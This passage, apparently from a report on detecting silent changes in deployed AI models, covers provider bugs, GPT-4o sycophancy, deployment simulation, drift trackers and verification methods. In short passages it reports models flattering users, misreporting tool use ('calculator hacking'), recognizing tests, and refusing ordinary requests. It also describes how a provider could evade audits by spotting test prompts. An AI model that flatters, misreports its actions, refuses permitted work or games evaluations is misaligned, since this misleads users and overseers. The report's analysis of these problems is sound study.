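| 0.18% (peak on Amazon Bedrock) | 5.04% | 5.8 million |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's own service, early August) | 5.16% | 295,000 |
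| 16% (worst hour) | 8.2% | 940 |
| 100% (only misrouted requests) | 25% | 46 |

A large provider has enough traffic to collect 295,000 requests, but it also needs to know which answers failed, and few users report failures. An offline evaluation would do worse. If 1,000 test prompts went through the faulty router, about eight would reach the wrong servers and cause one or two extra failures, but the total number of failures typically varies by about seven by chance.

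As the last row shows, a provider that compared failure rates by server type would need only a few dozen requests from the misconfigured servers. Anthropic had no reason to make that comparison until it suspected a routing problem.

Averages over requests also understate the effect on users. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests were not independent, because the router tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started. As a result, some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. This correlation also means an A/B test would need more requests than the table gives.

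Overlapping faults made the pattern harder to recognize. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so no single cause fit all the complaints. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company had no clear way to connect them to that day's routine traffic change. In Claude Code, Anthropic restored high reasoning effort on April 7, but the idle-session bug lasted until April 10. A user who still had trouble on April 8 could reasonably have concluded that reasoning effort had never been the problem.

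Anthropic's internal privacy controls restrict when engineers may look at conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls protect customers, but they kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers that would have helped them reproduce the bugs.

### Effects that build up over weeks

OpenAI said in its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short A/B test cannot measure those longer-term changes, however many users it includes.

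Suppose a flattering update raises user satisfaction by 3 points in the first week, but the effect drops by 1.5 points every week as people realize that the praise means little. It reaches zero in the third week and −4.5 points in the sixth, for a six-week average of −0.75 points. A one-week test would show a 3-point gain, and adding more users would only narrow the margin of error around it.

Some effects also take time to appear. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. When someone has used a new version for only three days, ChatGPT has stored few memories from those conversations. People who give up on the product also stop rating responses, so later ratings come only from those who stayed.

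A provider can study an update's long-term effects by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months, but it will get the results long after the launch. It also has to choose the right measure. OpenAI promised in its first statement to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would detect users who tire of flattery. That measure might miss users who come to depend on flattery, because they may stay and remain satisfied.

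### Did the remedies work?

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try updates before release.

Later figures on sycophancy are encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main non-reasoning model scored 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model was likely to improve on a similar test. Early A/B tests on real traffic are more convincing. In these, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. This is good evidence that OpenAI can reduce a trait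 once it measures it, but it doesn't show that the new process would catch a trait that nobody measures, such as the goblin mentions that spread through ChatGPT later that year.

OpenAI has since added tests for other traits. After working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, it created new evaluation sets to compare the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI also uses language models to search past conversations for moments when a user's mood worsens, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behavior. These searches can direct reviewers to problems that no test covers, but they seem poorly suited to finding flattery, which tends to improve people's moods.

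Anthropic's remedies in 2025 included more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve customers, a check for unexpected characters in answers and better tools for investigating feedback. It also switched from an approximate to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized "the apparent absence of unit tests" and the plan to rely more on evaluations. He has a point, since testing whether the approximate method returns the most probable token is more direct than waiting for a benchmark score to fall. But this bug depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, so a simple unit test could easily have passed.

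Seven months later, Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The new faults were in Claude Code rather than in the systems that run the model, and Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that those systems were unaffected. The monitoring it had promised in 2025 may have helped it do so, though the company doesn't say so.

Anthropic's remedies for Claude Code addressed the causes more directly. The company planned to have more of its staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change, and give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and a gradual rollout. It also asked two models to review the code that had caused the idle-session bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was one success on a bug Anthropic already knew about,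 and the company didn't report how often the models raised false alarms.

New faults still reach users, as the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed in September 2026.

### Replaying real conversations

Several of these failures arose because the prepared prompts didn't resemble what users did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to fix this. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated search looks for new kinds of misbehavior in the replies, and a grader model counts the known kinds. The team uses the resulting rates as forecasts and checks them against real traffic after the release.

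The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all reasoning models. For the main test, the team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about its use of tools. The team fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but made them with a method it had improved after GPT-5.4's release.

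OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across the releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, a much simpler forecast did nearly as well. It assumed that each kind of misbehavior would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues' method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds and less accurate for the other nine, and they found no overall advantage for it. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, their method was more accurate for eight. Those changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which kinds of misbehavior they will affect.

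The worst miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behavior had first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed conversations with that model, the automated search found the behavior, so the method would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release.

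Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, much as in the Claude Code case. The team had generated the replies with software other than what serves ChatGPT, and has since corrected this. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For the same reason, a simulation run on separate servers would miss faults like Anthropic's routing error.

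Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model can't safely edit real files or send real messages, so another language model invents the results of its actions. When the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was then, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time. Without those sources, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time.

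Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as evaluations.

The method can still miss rare problems. OpenAI expects it to measure problems as rare as about one in 200,000 replies, but a sample of 200,000 replies will contain no examples of a problem that rare 37 percent of the time. The ChatGPT sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

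For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during the life of one model than it changed from that model to the next, which suggests that testing at release isn't enough. The largest changes, however, came with new releases. Changes in what users asked, updates to the system prompt, and other adjustments that OpenAI made between releases could explain part of the variation during a model's life.

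The ChatGPT simulations also generated only one new reply per conversation. A single reply can't show a fault that gets worse from turn to turn, such as Claude Code's loss of its earlier reasoning, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

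## How reliable are users' complaints as a warning?

Users' complaints about GPT-4o, Claude and Claude Code turned out to be justified. But people also complain when a model hasn't changed, and users who correctly notice a problem are often mistaken about its cause.

### What users notice that tests miss

Users send far more requests than any test includes. Suppose a fault spoils 1 reply in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of triggering it, whereas a million people who each send ten messages a day would trigger it about 100 times a day.

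Users also work in ways that testers may not imitate. The 2026 bug that made Claude Code forgetful affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he wrote about it and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

People who use a model every day remember how it used to behave, so they can notice a change that nobody thought to measure, such as the goblins. Some also keep records. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". The director had audited 6,852 sessions, according to the blog Rentier Digital. Logs are much better evidence than memory because other people can check the counts. But these logs record ordinary work rather than a fixed set of tasks, so a change in the work could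 look like a change in the model.

### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of requests at random, and a million people each send it 20 requests a day. On any given day, about 43,000 of them will see at least five failures instead of the usual two, and about 2,400 will see at least seven. These users are right that the model failed them more often than usual that day, and they are more likely to post about it than people whose day was normal.

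In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story about aliens who cast doubt on religious history, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. Random variation could explain this, but refusals might also have become more common. Of the 168 votes in a poll attached to the article, 36 percent were for Claude being too preachy and 39 percent were for having no problems. People who open an article about Claude getting worse aren't a random sample of users, so the poll is weak evidence of how common such complaints are. Grush also complained about Sonnet 4.6, and Huang's measurements show that it began refusing two veterinary questions that summer.

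Tasks can also get harder, because people who trust a model give it more difficult work. If the model fails 10 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, a user whose share of hard tasks grows from 10 to 50 percent will see the overall failure rate rise from 13 to 25 percent.

Forums make complaints less reliable because people who read one start to reinterpret their own bad answers, so a hundred posts repeating one theory are not independent observations. People can also apply a true explanation to problems it didn't cause. Rentier Digital describes users who had seen Claude stop mid-reasoning for weeks and blamed their own prompts, then felt that Anthropic's 25-word limit explained everything, even though the limit was in place for only four days.

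Users can also mistake a tighter usage limit or a higher price for a worse model, but complaints about limits are still worth reading. Anthropic believes the idle-session bug caused separate reports of limits running out too fast. The program deleted old reasoning, so it could no longer reuse stored earlier work and used up people's allowances sooner.

### Confirmed and doubtful complaints

| Complaint | What later evidence supports |
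|---|---|
| GPT-4 had become less intelligent (2023) | Its habits changed, but nobody showed a general loss of ability |
| ChatGPT was lazy because it was December (2023) | OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, but the explanation is unproven |
| GPT-4o flattered users (April 2025) | OpenAI confirmed it and withdrew the update |
| Claude had got worse (August and September 2025) | Anthropic confirmed three infrastructure faults |
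| Claude Code had got worse (March and April 2026) | Anthropic confirmed three changes to the product |
| Claude refused and lectured more (July 2026) | Unconfirmed |

In both Anthropic cases, users were right about the decline but mostly wrong about the reason. In 2025, some suspected the company of throttling Claude or quietly changing the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic found bugs instead, and said it never deliberately reduced quality, even under heavy load.

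In 2026, many users believed that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, its more capable model. They were partly right, since Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort. The company told Axios that neither computing constraints nor Mythos was the reason, but outsiders can't easily check its motives. The AMD director's post, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, blamed changes in February, but the first change Anthropic confirmed came on March 4. Either the director got the date wrong or an earlier problem remains unexplained.

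The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 was also partly about the cause of users' complaints. That July, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and suggested that heavy users were noticing flaws they had missed before. Days later, Chen and colleagues published their comparison of the March and June versions, and many people took it as proof that the users were right.

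Welinder's explanation can't account for the changes the study measured in GPT-4's behavior. But the study tested only the API, so it can't show what users of the ChatGPT website had noticed.

People still misread the study's result on prime numbers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites GPT-4's lower score as evidence that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse at math problems, although GPT-3.5's score on the same test rose.

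### Did ChatGPT take a winter break?

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and left tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* One popular theory was that the model had learned from its training data that people work less in December.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, used the API to test whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when the date it is given is in December. He gave the model the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. Willison (2023) reports that the May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5 percent fewer. A t-test, which compares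 two averages, gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 million.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers aren't normally distributed. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he ran a more suitable test and found no difference. His objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because with samples this large the test works well even if individual lengths are far from normal, unless a few extreme answers dominate the averages.

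BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a failed replication that used ChainForge, a program for testing prompts, and had 80 answers per month and a p-value of 0.089. (Arawjo is the lead developer of ChainForge, so this may be the same attempt.) Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that much variation, an experiment with 80 answers per month would detect a real difference of 212 characters only about 56 percent of the time, so the failed replication is weak evidence against the effect.

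The design of Lynch's test is a bigger problem. Small changes to a system prompt can affect answer length, and he didn't compare two ordinary months, such as May and June, to see how much. All the answers came from one task, so the tiny p-value isn't evidence of an effect on other tasks. Even if the effect was real, answers that are 5 percent shorter don't explain why ChatGPT left work unfinished. The complaints about laziness could be right even if the seasonal theory is wrong.

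### Could the public trackers have caught these faults?

Since 2025, several volunteers and small companies have tried to replace impressions with fixed tests. One effort, DailyBench, ended after 40 days because of its cost, which had reached about $200. It used a version of HELM Lite, a collection of standard benchmarks, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

Later trackers have concentrated on coding agents. Marginlab runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, directly in Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the significance thresholds below. A real drop as large as the threshold would be significant only about half the time, so the last column shows the drop that would be significant 80 percent of the time.

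| Period | Tasks | Change needed for significance | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | About 20 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | About 7 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | About 3 points |

These thresholds appear to treat the earlier pass rate as exactly known. If that rate is uncertain too, the tracker can detect only larger drops. For example, a difference between two single days would have to reach nearly 20 points to be significant.

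Such a tracker had little chance of catching two of the three Claude Code problems. The word limit lowered scores on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3 percent and lasted four days. Marginlab would have run 200 tasks in that time, so only a drop of about 7 points or more would have been statistically significant. The idle-session bug would have appeared only if the tests paused for an hour. The lower reasoning effort lasted about a month, so the tracker could have detected it if it reduced scores by at least 3 points and the tests used the default setting.

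The closest thing to a success came in January 2026. While programmers were discussing a daily tracker's results online, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and had already removed it on January 28. With 50 tasks a day, a drop over those two days would have had to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant.

Running more tasks would help, but Marginlab's operator estimated that even 50 a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. An automated check in OpenAI's audit also flagged 27.4 percent of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks as broken. If no answer can pass those tasks, a 10-point drop on the others would lower the overall score by only about 7 points.

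Noise in a tracker's results can also look like real drift. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's pass rate fell from a baseline of 65 percent to about 52 percent, and calls this a real drift. Brown doesn't say how many tasks the 52 percent covers. With 50 tasks, the 13-point drop would fall just short of Marginlab's one-day threshold, though the same drop over a whole week would be convincing. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits when readers lose faith in any one of them.

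AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives more information about its method's errors. The site runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and tests reasoning and tool use daily. It looks for lasting declines with a method related to the CUSUM chart. In simulations with daily noise of 3 points, the method detected a 3-point drop within 30 days 88 percent of the time, after a median of 15 days. It always detected a 5-point drop, after a median of 7 days. Each series had a false alarm about once every 4,400 days.

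The site's earlier alarms were much less reliable. Until September 13, 2026, its hourly test reported an incident whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10 percent, without checking whether chance could explain the fall. The site has since retracted all 446 resulting incidents. It also tests models through their APIs, so it would have missed the Claude Code faults. On November 8, 2026, none of its 75 detectors had fired, according to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*.

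Some smaller trackers have no protection against noise. LLM Weather sends seven fixed prompts six times a day and reports a regression whenever an answer goes from correct to incorrect, according to its *About & Methodology*. If an unchanged model randomly got each prompt wrong just 2 percent of the time, the site would report a false regression on more than half of all days. *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks 50 science questions twice a day through an ordinary Claude subscription. Its operator had to delete 21 results affected by usage caps or server failures, which could easily have been mistaken for a decline in the model.

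Of the possible early warnings, the most suggestive came from GardenBench, a set of about 100 short everyday tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, 2026, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection but don't claim to have proved one. About half of the day-to-day changes in any fluctuating score are dips, so a single small dip shortly before an announcement is very weak evidence. A full run across all the models costs about $50, and by August the team could no longer afford to test GPT-5.6 Sol every day.

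Testing once a day at a fixed hour also misses changes within the day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. About 20 percent of the variance in its performance came from regular cycles consistent with daily and weekly rhythms. Users who say a model is worse at certain hours may therefore be right. However, the study covers only one problem and one model, and it does not show that anyone lowered quality on purpose.

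None of these trackers appears to have documented a clear alarm that came before users' complaints about a confirmed fault.

### Counting complaints

A provider could monitor the number of complaints for changes over time. Suppose a service normally gets 100 complaints a day, and people affected by a fault are five times as likely to complain. A fault that affects 1 percent of users raises the expected number to 104, which is well within the normal variation of about 10. A fault that affects 30 percent raises it to 220, which would be easy to notice.

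If a news story about the model doubles everyone's willingness to complain, the number of complaints rises from 100 to 200 even if the model has no fault. Complaints also prompt other complaints, so their number varies more from day to day than it would if users complained independently. This helps explain why Anthropic found the first reports in August 2025 hard to tell from ordinary feedback.

False alarms are also common. Brown writes that a thread asking whether Claude Code is getting worse attracts wide attention "every few weeks", which would be a dozen or more times a year. Anthropic's two detailed explanations from 2025 and 2026 covered six faults or changes in total, and several threads may concern the same one. Most such threads are therefore probably not about a new fault, though some may reflect real problems that nobody confirmed.

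The kind of complaint is more informative than the total number. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of problems that users reported with language models, found that 1.83 percent of the reports were about performance that degraded over time. If that category doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by less than 2 percent. Reports of specific symptoms are even more informative. Thai characters almost never appear in English answers, so a few independent reports of them are stronger evidence of a fault than hundreds of posts saying that Claude feels dumber.

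Complaints also don't show how often sessions go badly, because people rarely post about the ones that went well. Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, announced a tool that asks developers to rate their coding sessions, and called these ratings "the earliest, most reliable signal available". The ratings do give a rate of bad sessions, but the raters are volunteers who read the same forums as everyone else, so complaints there may influence them. Code Canary also launched a week after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, so it has no ratings from before the change.

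To find out how closely perceived decline follows actual decline, researchers would need to collect such ratings and run a fixed benchmark on the same product for months, including periods when nothing changed. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. A provider could also falsely tell some raters that it had just updated the model. Any drop in their ratings would show how much expectation alone contributes.

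## What would make model changes visible to those who depend on them?

A customer who wants to avoid unexpected changes can start by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias, but a snapshot fixes at most the model's weights. Anthropic tells developers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, "an infrastructure update is the most likely cause." Facchini cites Anthropic's redeployment of Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, which added a new safety filter but left the weights unchanged, so customers who had pinned that model still got the filter.

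A business that runs an open model on its own computers can freeze the filters, software and system prompt along with the model. But it has to pay for the hardware, and it can't run closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude this way.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning also stops working when the provider retires the model. The notice that customers get varies widely:

| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Recent example |
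|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removal date only |
| Google | None | Gemini 3.7 Flash: no advance notice in the changelog |

The entries for Mistral and Together AI come from Facchini, who examined the documentation and contract terms of six companies in October 2026. Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in two cases, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large, and in both the actual notice was shorter. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1. The shortfall isn't typical of OpenAI, which gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1.

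Companies can also shorten the minimum notice they promise. In August 2025, Anthropic generally promised at least six months on its *Model deprecations* page, but the minimum there is now 60 days. The promise appears in Anthropic's documentation, not in its commercial terms. Facchini found no contract at any of the six companies that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes.

How a provider handles requests after retiring a model matters as much as how much notice it gives. Requests to Anthropic's retired models return an error, which is disruptive but hard to miss. Google often redirects requests to a newer model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer's program would have kept running, and a customer who didn't read the changelog might never have known the model had changed.

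Google also said on September 18 that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated", meaning it had not scheduled them for removal. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2 and redirected its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1. Users of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will get two weeks' notice before a similar redirect on December 15. Google warned that the replacement may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make requests slower and more expensive.

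### Identifiers and changelogs

Customers wouldn't have to watch a changelog if every response included an identifier for the system that produced it. In 2023, OpenAI introduced something close to this, the system fingerprint, which is a short code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other server settings (OpenAI, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023).

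The fingerprint was awkward to use. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that four requests to one GPT-3.5 model returned two different codes. A monitor can work around this by keeping a list of all the codes it has seen and reacting only to new ones. But OpenAI's API reference page *Chat* now lists the fingerprint as deprecated.

The model name in a response is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. Facchini's measurements of Claude Fable 5.1 changed within five weeks, although the returned name stayed the same. A provider could instead return a separate hash for each layer, such as the weights, the serving software, the system prompt and the filters. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Customers would learn which layer had changed without seeing its contents, but they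 would have to trust the provider to report the hashes honestly.

A changelog is easy to read but contains only what the provider considers worth mentioning. OpenAI chose not to announce the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it couldn't have announced GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins because nobody there knew about it. Even a complete changelog would list only what the provider had altered, so customers would still need tests to find out how the model's answers had changed.

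### Checking that the right model answered

Technical verification reduces the need to trust the provider. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Token-DiFR. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence, so a verifier with the same weights and seed can work out which token the model should have picked.

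Suppose the verifier's preferred token is $\hat t$ and the provider returned $t^*$. The method measures how far the returned token fell behind:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. A gap of 0.1 between the two totals could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious, especially if similar gaps kept appearing. With an honest provider, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens of output. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different chips, because normal rounding differences were larger.

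Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, since the verifier can process the finished text all at once. The verifier needs the provider's seed, except at temperature zero, where there is no noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can run that check today. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could do it. Providers may have good reason to run such checks themselves, since the checks could expose faults like the one that made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token in 2025.

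In other methods, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the final layer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it fails to detect small deviations such as quantization, whereas their own version, Activation-DiFR, can detect a 4-bit model from only two tokens. These records typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token. A provider could evade these checks by producing the text some other way, running it through the advertised model afterward and sending the resulting activations.

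Zero-knowledge proofs would close most of these gaps. They let a provider prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, so they could work for closed models. But they are prohibitively slow. Based on figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take about 23 days for preparing the cryptographic commitments and another 18 for generating the proofs.

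Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. It runs the model in a protected part of the chip, which can sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. When Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B this way, the server produced 15 percent fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but only 3 percent fewer when handling 64. The provider has to install suitable chips and publish enough information for outsiders to interpret the signed statement, and customers have to trust the chip maker.

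The table shows which changes each measure would prevent or reveal:

| Measure | New weights | New serving software or chips | New system prompt, filter or router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Prevents them until retirement or a redirect | No protection | No protection |
| System fingerprint | Reveals them | Reveals them | Only if the provider includes these layers |
| Changelog | If the provider reports them | If the provider reports them | If the provider reports them |
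| Token-DiFR | Reveals them | If the effect exceeds normal rounding differences | If they change the answer being checked |
| Trusted hardware | Reveals them | Reveals them | Only if these layers run in the protected area |

### When a provider can recognize the test

An outside audit can show what customers receive only if the provider handles the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and send them to the advertised model while a cheaper model handles ordinary traffic. It could return the right logprobs for those questions too. They describe this as a possible attack and did not catch a provider doing it.

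If a provider can recognize an auditor's test questions, it can answer all of them with the advertised model, so sending more doesn't help. Auditors can make their questions harder to recognize by using varied, ordinary-looking prompts and ordinary accounts. A stronger approach is to check randomly chosen answers that real customers have already received, as Token-DiFR allows, because the provider can't know in advance which ones auditors will pick. If a provider substituted 1 percent of answers, a random sample of 500 would contain at least one substitute 99 percent of the time.

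### What the law requires when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk systems. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must have it assessed first, and again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, Article 25 makes that company responsible as the system's provider. Article 72 requires monitoring for as long as the system is in use.

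These duties are hard to fulfill when another company controls the model. Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool built on GPT-6. It must monitor the tool, but OpenAI decides when the model changes. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such changes. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for firms like this one, and it requires written agreements between sellers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their components. Those agreements could sensibly include a duty to report changes.

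The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Companies should therefore check which duties already apply to them.

In New York City, the yearly bias audit of an employer's hiring software stays valid even if the underlying model changes. If changes happened at random at the rate found in the 2025 logprob monitoring, 0.86 a year, an employer would be using a model different from the audited one for an average of about four months out of every 12. Many of those changes probably wouldn't affect bias, but the employer can't tell without another test.

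Facchini proposes that a model change should trigger a new audit, and that providers should have to announce such changes. The new audit should also check outcomes that the old one did not measure. When DeepSeek's newer model replaced its predecessor in the investment experiment, the gap in the amounts given to funded founders from elite and other universities fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Measuring only the amounts would have shown an improvement, but the gap in how often the two groups got funded at all rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

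A full audit after every software update would be expensive, so a short screening test could show which updates need one. Yearly audits would still be useful, because audits triggered only by announcements would miss every change that a provider didn't disclose or didn't notice.

### Why providers change models without notice

Some changes can't wait for a notice period. Nobody would benefit if a provider waited 60 days to fix a bug that put Thai characters in English answers, or to block a newly discovered jailbreak. Microsoft normally schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch, but reserves the right to withdraw the model sooner for security or compliance problems.

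Disclosure can also create risks. A detailed description of a new filter could help people get around it, and competitors could use details of quantization to learn how a company saves money. If a provider announced every small adjustment, customers might stop reading the announcements.

Cost is the main argument against keeping old versions available. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number, and that it retires old models to make room for new ones. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but customers can't send requests to weights in storage.

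These are good reasons for making urgent changes without advance notice and for retiring old models, but much weaker reasons for staying silent afterward. A provider could report that it changed a safety filter on July 1 without explaining how the filter works. Customers would then know when to rerun their tests, and attackers would gain little, since they can already retry their prompts every day. Putting codes in each response would also avoid sending customers too many announcements, because software could compare the codes automatically.

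### What a business can do now

A business can begin by saving, for each request, the date, the model name it asked for, the model name and any fingerprint the server returned, the settings and the full answer. It should also save the exact prompt and the rules for scoring answers, as Facchini recommends, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly, where the service allows it, protects against a change in the default. A program can also check for planned retirements, since OpenAI's list of models now includes shutdown dates.

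The next step is a regression suite, a fixed set of the business's own prompts with a way to score the answers. A bank might include common customer questions, requests its chatbot should refuse, and harmless requests that resemble those. Suppose an update makes 7 percent of the answers worse and 2 percent better. With the paired design described earlier, about 275 prompts would detect this net loss of 5 points 80 percent of the time. The business should store the suite outside the provider's platform. OpenAI, for example, scheduled both its own evaluation service and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026.

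Running the whole suite every day can get expensive, so it makes sense to run a cheap identity test often and the full suite when that test raises an alarm. One-token tests are the cheapest where they work, but newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, and Google has deprecated its temperature setting. Where one-token tests don't work, the multiple-choice identity test can be used instead, and running it daily would cost about $1 to $18 a year.

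If one run of the regression suite costs $10, running it daily would cost $3,650 a year. The business could instead run it once a month and after each alarm from a daily identity test. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, that test would raise about four false alarms a year. If two real changes also triggered alarms, the suite would run 18 times, costing $180 plus the cost of the identity test. Repeating the identity test before starting the suite would remove most of the false alarms.

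The monthly runs are meant to catch changes that the identity test misses. Both tests should use the same service, account type and settings as the business's customers.

If the suite finds a regression, the business can adjust its prompts, return to an older snapshot or switch providers. It can also send the provider saved answers from before and after the change, which are more useful than a complaint that the model seems worse. During a notice period, the business can run the old and new models side by side on the same prompts.
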